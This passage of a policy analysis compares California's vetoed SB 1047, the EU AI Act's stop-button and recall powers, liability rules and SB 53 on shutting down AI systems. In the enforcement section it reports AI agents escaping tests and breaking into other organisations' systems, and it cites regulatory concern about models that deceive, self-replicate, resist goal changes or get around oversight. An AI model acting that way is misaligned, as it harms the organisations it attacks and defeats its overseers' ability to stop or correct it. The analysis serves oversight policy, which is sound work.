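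Anthropic's argument is stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because people can remove a model's refusals once they have its weights. The final bill limited developers' liability to harm that their models materially enabled. Calvin explained that a developer would not have been liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This would have protected developers whose models gave attackers little help, but it would have done less for developers of the most capable open-weight models.

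Critics also expected the bill to discourage open releases of models. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, argued that this would strengthen the largest companies. They also thought it would do little for safety, because a developer in another state could publish a similar model and Californians could download it. They proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons as an alternative.

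Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that large companies would not abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. This was a good answer to the fear, raised by Lofgren and repeated by OpenAI, that companies would leave the state, but it did not address a foreign laboratory that did no business in California and published its model weights online. In that case, physical controls might help against biological weapons but would not prevent a cyberattack.

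Lofgren also wrote that entrepreneurs would not build products around a hosted model that its developer could turn off at any time. Developers of hosted models already had that power, and SB 1047 would not have extended it, though the bill might have made customers more aware of their dependence on developers.

Other opponents thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that biological, nuclear and similar risks were matters of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener responded that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was largely fair, since the letter dealt mainly with who should regulate. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be better placed in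 theory but doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress has not yet acted.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had answered such complaints in June. It considered the duties modest because they covered only very expensive models and broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

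### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed every floor vote comfortably, but its support narrowed. The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate then gave final approval by 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

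Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. In the August votes, the bill had enough support in the Senate but was five votes short of an override in the Assembly. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already written to Newsom objecting to the bill and, according to OpenAI, encouraged him to veto it if it passed in its existing form.

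In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also thought the state had a role in addressing national security risks, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

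SB 1047 did have the gap he described. A company might spend $20 million training a model on biological data and produce something more useful to a weapons maker than any general chatbot, and the bill would not have required the company to test it. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Falling chip prices would have widened the gap.

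The bill's omission of small models was a better reason to extend it than to veto it. The veto blocked the testing duty for large models without adding one for small models. Newsom did not propose a lower threshold, and one would have imposed costs on the startups that many opponents wanted to protect. Bengio and colleagues had defended the $100 million threshold because it exempted nearly all of those startups. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also said that developers of extremely powerful AI now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

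Newsom offered no evidence for his warning that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. People might well have assumed that the state was checking every dangerous model, but any law with limited coverage carries that risk, including the more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Those distinctions are useful for regulating software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power station, but less so for preventing the development of weapons, because someone seeking help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The danger then depends more on the model's abilities than on where a business has deployed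 it.

Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, liability for misuse or open-weight models, so his veto reveals little about whether he would have accepted a kill-switch requirement in a bill with different thresholds. He called for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to design a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

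## The EU AI Act's stop button for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which entered into force four weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1047, contains a stop requirement for high-risk systems. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it cost very little to train. Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring this kind of distinction.

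Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed the range of systems they cover, but did not change the wording of Articles 14, 20, 26 and 79, the main provisions on stopping a system.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14(1) and (2) of the amended Act (European Commission version dated 27 July 2026), a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

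Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the product where technically feasible, such as a stop button on the operator's screen, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as keeping a trained operator on shift who can switch to manual control. Either type can satisfy the paragraph, and a provider can use both.

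Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
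- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from physical features, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

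### How much the wording leaves open

The last item in paragraph 4 covers a power to intervene "or" interrupt. On a literal reading, a provider might comply by letting the operator adjust a running system but not halt it. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the words about a stop button almost pointless, but the text does not rule it out.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers more discretion over whether to include a stop button. A recruiter can ignore a program's ranking of applicants and close the program, so a stop button would add little. But if a system opens and closes switches on an electricity network by itself, its provider would struggle to justify leaving out a way to halt it.

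The provider makes this judgment first, often with no outside check before the product goes on sale. Article 43 lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including electricity supply.

Article 14 also sets no time limit for the halt. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is stricter in its guide, which is not legally binding. It advises that every high-risk system should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy the deployer gives it.

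### What a safe state means on an electricity network

Suppose an island's electricity company uses an AI system to control batteries. The system monitors the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), and releases power from them when supply falls short of demand.

This system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A program that only picked the cheapest hour to charge the batteries would probably not count as a safety component, because the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for optimisation or convenience unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

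An operator sees the system behaving strangely and presses stop. The batteries are supplying 10 megawatts at that moment, and they cut out at once. The island's running generators have a total capacity of 200 megawatts. As they cover the gap, their rotating parts slow down and the frequency drops. Assume that the rotation stores enough energy to supply the generators' full output for four seconds, a plausible figure for conventional plants:

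- missing power: 10 ÷ 200 = 5%
- initial fall in frequency: 5% × 50 Hz ÷ (2 × 4 seconds) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second
- time to fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz at that rate: 1 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 3.2 seconds

If the island's protective equipment starts disconnecting customers at 49 Hz and no other power source responds first, some customers lose electricity about three seconds after the operator presses the button, which means the AI system has halted in an unsafe state.

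The Act does not define "safe state". The term comes from safety engineering, where the international standard IEC 61508 uses it to mean the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. According to the standard, some equipment is safe only while it is being continuously controlled. A train is usually safe once it stops, but an electricity network always needs someone or something to balance supply and demand.

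The most sensible reading is that the AI system on the island must stop while the network keeps running. The batteries could hold their current output, but this would work only until demand changed. Passing control to a conventional controller that follows fixed rules would be better. That controller would already have to be running with up-to-date readings from the network, and the company would have to test the transfer regularly. The provider cannot do all of this from outside, so it would have to specify some measures for the company to carry out, as paragraph 3 allows.

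The safest way to stop may be slow. Reducing the batteries' output over ten minutes would give other generators time to start. But an intruder who had taken over the AI system could use those ten minutes to do more damage. The company might therefore want a gradual stop for ordinary faults and an immediate transfer to the conventional controller for emergencies. Article 14 does not explain how to weigh speed against continuity.

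AESIA pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, which should allow the deployer to recover the process that the system supported. An office that awards welfare payments may be able to wait until the next morning for that recovery, but on the island the fallback has to take over before the grid frequency drops.

### Who has to stop the system

Three other articles set out when someone has to stop or remove a system:

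| Who must act | What triggers the duty | What they must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Article 26) | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority; suspend use | Notice "without undue delay"; no separate limit for the suspension |
| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate | Immediately |
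| National authority (Article 79) | A finding that a system suspected of presenting a risk breaches the Act | Order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it | The company gets 15 working days at most |

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority matters because an operator who has to phone a manager before pressing stop may act too late.

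The deployer's duty to suspend use is stronger than SB 1047's shutdown conditions because the EU sets the condition in law instead of leaving it to the company. A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights can trigger the duty even if it is far smaller than a critical harm. But the risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, under the product-safety law that the Act borrows from.

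The article makes no exception for essential services. If the island company had reason to think that normal use of its system might injure people, it would have to suspend the system even though the batteries were keeping the lights on. A company without a fallback would have to choose between breaking the law and risking a blackout.

*Article 20* makes the provider mainly responsible for other customers' copies of the product. Under the Act, withdrawing a product prevents further supply, while recalling it can mean getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal alone would not stop a system that the island had already installed.

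Article 20 does not require the provider to have a remote switch, so if the island runs the software on its own computers, the provider may be able to do little more than send an urgent notice or an update.

A provider must correct or remove a system that breaches the Act, but Article 20 does not expressly require it to disable a dangerous system that complies with the Act. If a system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities.

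### How quickly an authority can order a recall

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, with support from central EU bodies, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities, so the island would deal with its own country's regulator even if a large AI company supplied both the model and the system.

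Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company responsible to make the system comply, withdraw it or recall it. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, so it can amount to a shutdown order.

The company has at most 15 working days to comply. The authority can set a shorter deadline, and some product laws require one. But the evaluation comes first, and the article sets no limit on how long it may take. EU product law also normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, though the authority can skip this step in urgent cases.

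If the company does not act, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the product on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. If neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For AI practices that the Act bans outright, the period is 30 days.

The company also has to correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. Article 82 also lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

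This procedure is more like the recall of a faulty car than an emergency stop. It would suit a battery controller that regularly misjudges demand in cold weather. If an AI agent were breaking into water companies' computers, an authority would need to use the urgent exception and set a deadline of hours. Even then, it would depend on the AI company to find and stop the copies of the agent.

A provider or deployer that breaches its main high-risk duties under the EU Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Unlike SB 1047's penalties for developers, these fines do not depend on harm or an imminent threat.

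### Whether overseers notice in time

Article 14 relies on a person noticing a problem and deciding to intervene. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people will do so reliably.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flying task. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events. On a few occasions the aid failed to give an alert, although the gauges still showed the correct reading. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59 per cent of those events, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it.

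The students in the simple simulator were not trained network operators, but experience does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the scans. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

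The experiments show that people can miss a machine's mistakes even when they have the information to spot them. Neither tested a stop button, so the figures do not measure how often an operator would fail to press one. The radiologists had a scan to examine each time, whereas an operator watching a battery controller that has worked for months has less reason to look closely and may have only seconds to act.

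Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias may not be enough to prevent it. AESIA suggests that the provider include a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes during tests and training, and that the deployer check whether staff catch them. In one of its examples, a system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood readings, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA limits this mode to test environments because a deliberate mistake in real use could injure someone.

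This is a sensible way to find weak overseers and badly designed screens. AESIA cites no trial showing that the training improves performance months later, when staff no longer expect a planted mistake.

AESIA also generally recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. A doctor can review insulin doses in advance, but nobody can approve each action of a battery that has to respond within a second or two. On the island, automatic limits on the AI system's actions would probably protect customers better than relying on an operator to react in time. The operator could still use the stop button for problems that develop more slowly.

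### Draft standards and guidance

Companies should eventually get more detail from technical standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for one on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. If a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

The German standards body published a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to its Serbian counterpart, ISS (2026), the draft contains requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems and is not specific to any sector. A general standard could require every provider to define a safe state and test how the system reaches it. The provider, the network company and energy regulators will probably still have to decide what that state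 should be on an electricity network.

The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they confirm that a high-risk system stays in the category even if a person is in charge of it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by promising that someone will review every decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves advice on meeting the high-risk requirements to later guidelines.

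### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply mostly from August 2026. The EU postponed them because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- 2 August 2026: Article 79 began to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Until the high-risk duties start, authorities can use it only for breaches of rules already in effect, such as the bans on certain AI practices.
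- 2 December 2027: Articles 14, 20 and 26 start to apply to systems in the listed sensitive areas, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure such as the island's network.
- 2 August 2028: the same articles start to apply to high-risk systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as some medical devices.

Some regulated products may never have to follow Article 14 itself. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. The Omnibus also moved machinery, including industrial robots, out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

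Older systems have a larger exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a battery controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The island could install a new unit in 2029 without a stop procedure that meets Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

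## The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models

A frontier model on its own is not an AI system under the EU AI Act, so Article 14's stop requirement does not apply to it. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If the island's battery controller ran on a large company's model, the operator would need a way to halt the controller, but the model could keep serving other users.

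AI agents usually count as systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply to them. But an agent that writes software is not high-risk merely because it acts without supervision, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models require the developers of the most capable models to control "systemic risk". Since August 2026, the rules have also let the Commission ask a developer to take a model off the EU market. They do not expressly require developers to be able to shut a model down.

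### Which models carry the extra duties

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and sets no minimum training cost. At $2 an hour for each of the hypothetical chips described earlier, a run of that size would cost about $14 million, and 25,000 chips would finish it in less than 12 days.

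The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission, the developer can argue at that point that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models, but only for models that rival the most advanced ones. The $20 million biology model discussed with his veto would exceed 10^25 operations on these figures, but it might still fall outside the rules because a general-purpose model has to handle a wide range of tasks.

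Developers of open-weight models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### What the developer has to do

The Commission summarises the additional duties, which come from Article 55, as follows:

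- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft, misuse and malfunction.

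*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that these developers must address. A developer that could not stop its own model would struggle to show that it had mitigated that risk, so the Act may indirectly require a shutdown capability.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

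The Code's Safety and Security chapter describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must assess every systemic-risk model for this risk and for the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must consider tendencies such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

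A signatory also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again before continuing. Because the promise covers development, it could require a company to pause a training run.

As with SB 1047's shutdown conditions, the developer sets its own criteria. The Code limits them only in general terms and sets no deadline for stopping a model that fails them.

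Its reporting deadlines are more precise. They run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

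The company must then provide an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any safety incident. If a developer's agent broke into another company's network, the deadline for telling California would have been two days earlier than the Code's deadline for telling the Commission.

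Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta is the most prominent developer that did not, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed, but Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025.

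Meta still has to obey the Act itself. Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their practices in more detail.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. Those powers escalate in this order:

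1. **Information request.** Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request sets a deadline and warns of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request technical access, including to source code.
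3. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may open one before requesting information, access or measures. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue that precedes measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. **Measures.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to meet its basic duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
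5. **Fine.** *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Evaluations depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. The law firm Orrick writes in *The EU AI Act* that the Commission has no direct power to inspect a model developer's premises or interview its staff. It can do both when it supervises an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. When it supervises only the model, it has to rely on documents and the access the developer grants, and can fine a developer that refuses.

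### Whether a "request" binds

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw a model. The request is in practice an order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

The developer could respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and could then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. But Article 93 does not let the Commission itself switch off the model, so a company willing to pay the fine might keep selling it. Article 101 lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, only in its explanation of how to set the amount.

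Article 93 also sets a stricter condition for requesting mitigation than for requesting more severe measures. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, it means the Commission could request a recall without evaluating the model, as long as the recall was "necessary and appropriate". A judge would probably still want strong evidence for such a drastic step.

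That reading affects how quickly the Commission could act, because an evaluation could take months. The articles set no minimum period for any step, and the structured dialogue is optional. Orrick notes that developers normally have a right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure, except in emergencies. On paper, then, the Commission could request a withdrawal within days.

More detailed procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026. The consultation draft included interim measures for urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The summary of the final rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers access to models, experts, hearings and limitation periods, but does not mention interim measures.

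### A model that runs outside the EU

Withdrawal takes a model off the EU market. A developer could comply by cutting off its European customers while still running the same model on servers in Virginia for everyone else. An agent built on that model could still reach computers at a hospital in Lyon over the internet. Withdrawal also would not halt a training run or delete open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

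A mitigation request might affect customers outside the EU. If the Commission asked a developer to retrain a model so that it refused to break into computer networks, and the developer ran a single version worldwide, customers everywhere would get the change. A company might also find it simpler to withdraw a model everywhere than to maintain a separate European service, but the Act does not require it to do so.

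### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic had said that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before making their incidents public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

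The EU sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August, although Mondaq dates them to the 29th. In one set, the EU asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

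In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon in November that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. She said that both had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the questions to 6 November. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*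 (2026), they covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

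Four months after its powers began, the Commission had publicly confirmed only the first formal step against either company. If ECO and KultureGeek have the dates right, answers to the last round of questions took 18 days. That pace is reasonable for preparing a fine but far too slow for stopping an agent that is still breaking into computers.

Staffing may also limit how quickly the Commission can act. The AI Office had more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and says outside experts qualified to test those models are even scarcer. Uuk reports that several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers,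 up to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies to these incidents. The Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers a model that escapes during a test. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

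This answer does not fit the Act's text well. The Act's test is whether a developer has placed a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Losing control of a model does not amount to offering it to customers.

The Commission has better arguments. Its guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that already sells the model in the EU can also hardly claim an exclusion that ends at release. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

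If the lawyers are right, the EU's duties might not apply to an unreleased model, no matter how much damage it did, but SB 1047's shutdown duty would have applied from the start of training.

### Who pays for the damage

Fines under the Act do not compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

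The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Liability is strict, but a claimant still has to prove that a defect caused the damage.

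Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, courts must also presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. Once Article 14 applies, the lack of a required stop procedure could therefore help someone injured by the island's battery controller. Courts also consider any recall when deciding whether a product was defective, so a successful request under Article 93 might help later claimants.

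Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted could claim. A patient could claim if the missing records led to wrong treatment that injured her and she could prove the agent was defective.

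The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer group that published a model's weights would probably not be liable. If the insurer in the earlier example had built its claims software on those weights and sold that software to other firms, the insurer could be liable to individuals harmed by a defect in the model.

Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the old 1985 directive, which does not clearly say whether software is a product. Someone injured by an AI system released in November 2026 may therefore have a harder case than someone injured by a version released after 9 December.

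## State laws passed after the veto

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin called SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions.

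None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut down a model or allows officials to order a shutdown. The table compares them with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
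| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Published safety document | Protocol, including shutdown conditions | Framework | Framework | Framework, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
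| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### Who has to comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and other training count towards the total. For example, a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations for its first training run and another 4 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

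SB 53 has no test based on computing costs, so falling chip prices cannot take a model out of its scope. Most of its duties, however, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's objection to selecting models by cost and computing power, because it kept the computing threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged in the act's opening findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

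Frontier developers with less revenue must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a laboratory with $50 million in revenue that concealed a serious incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same gap.

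### What a developer has to publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to serious incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

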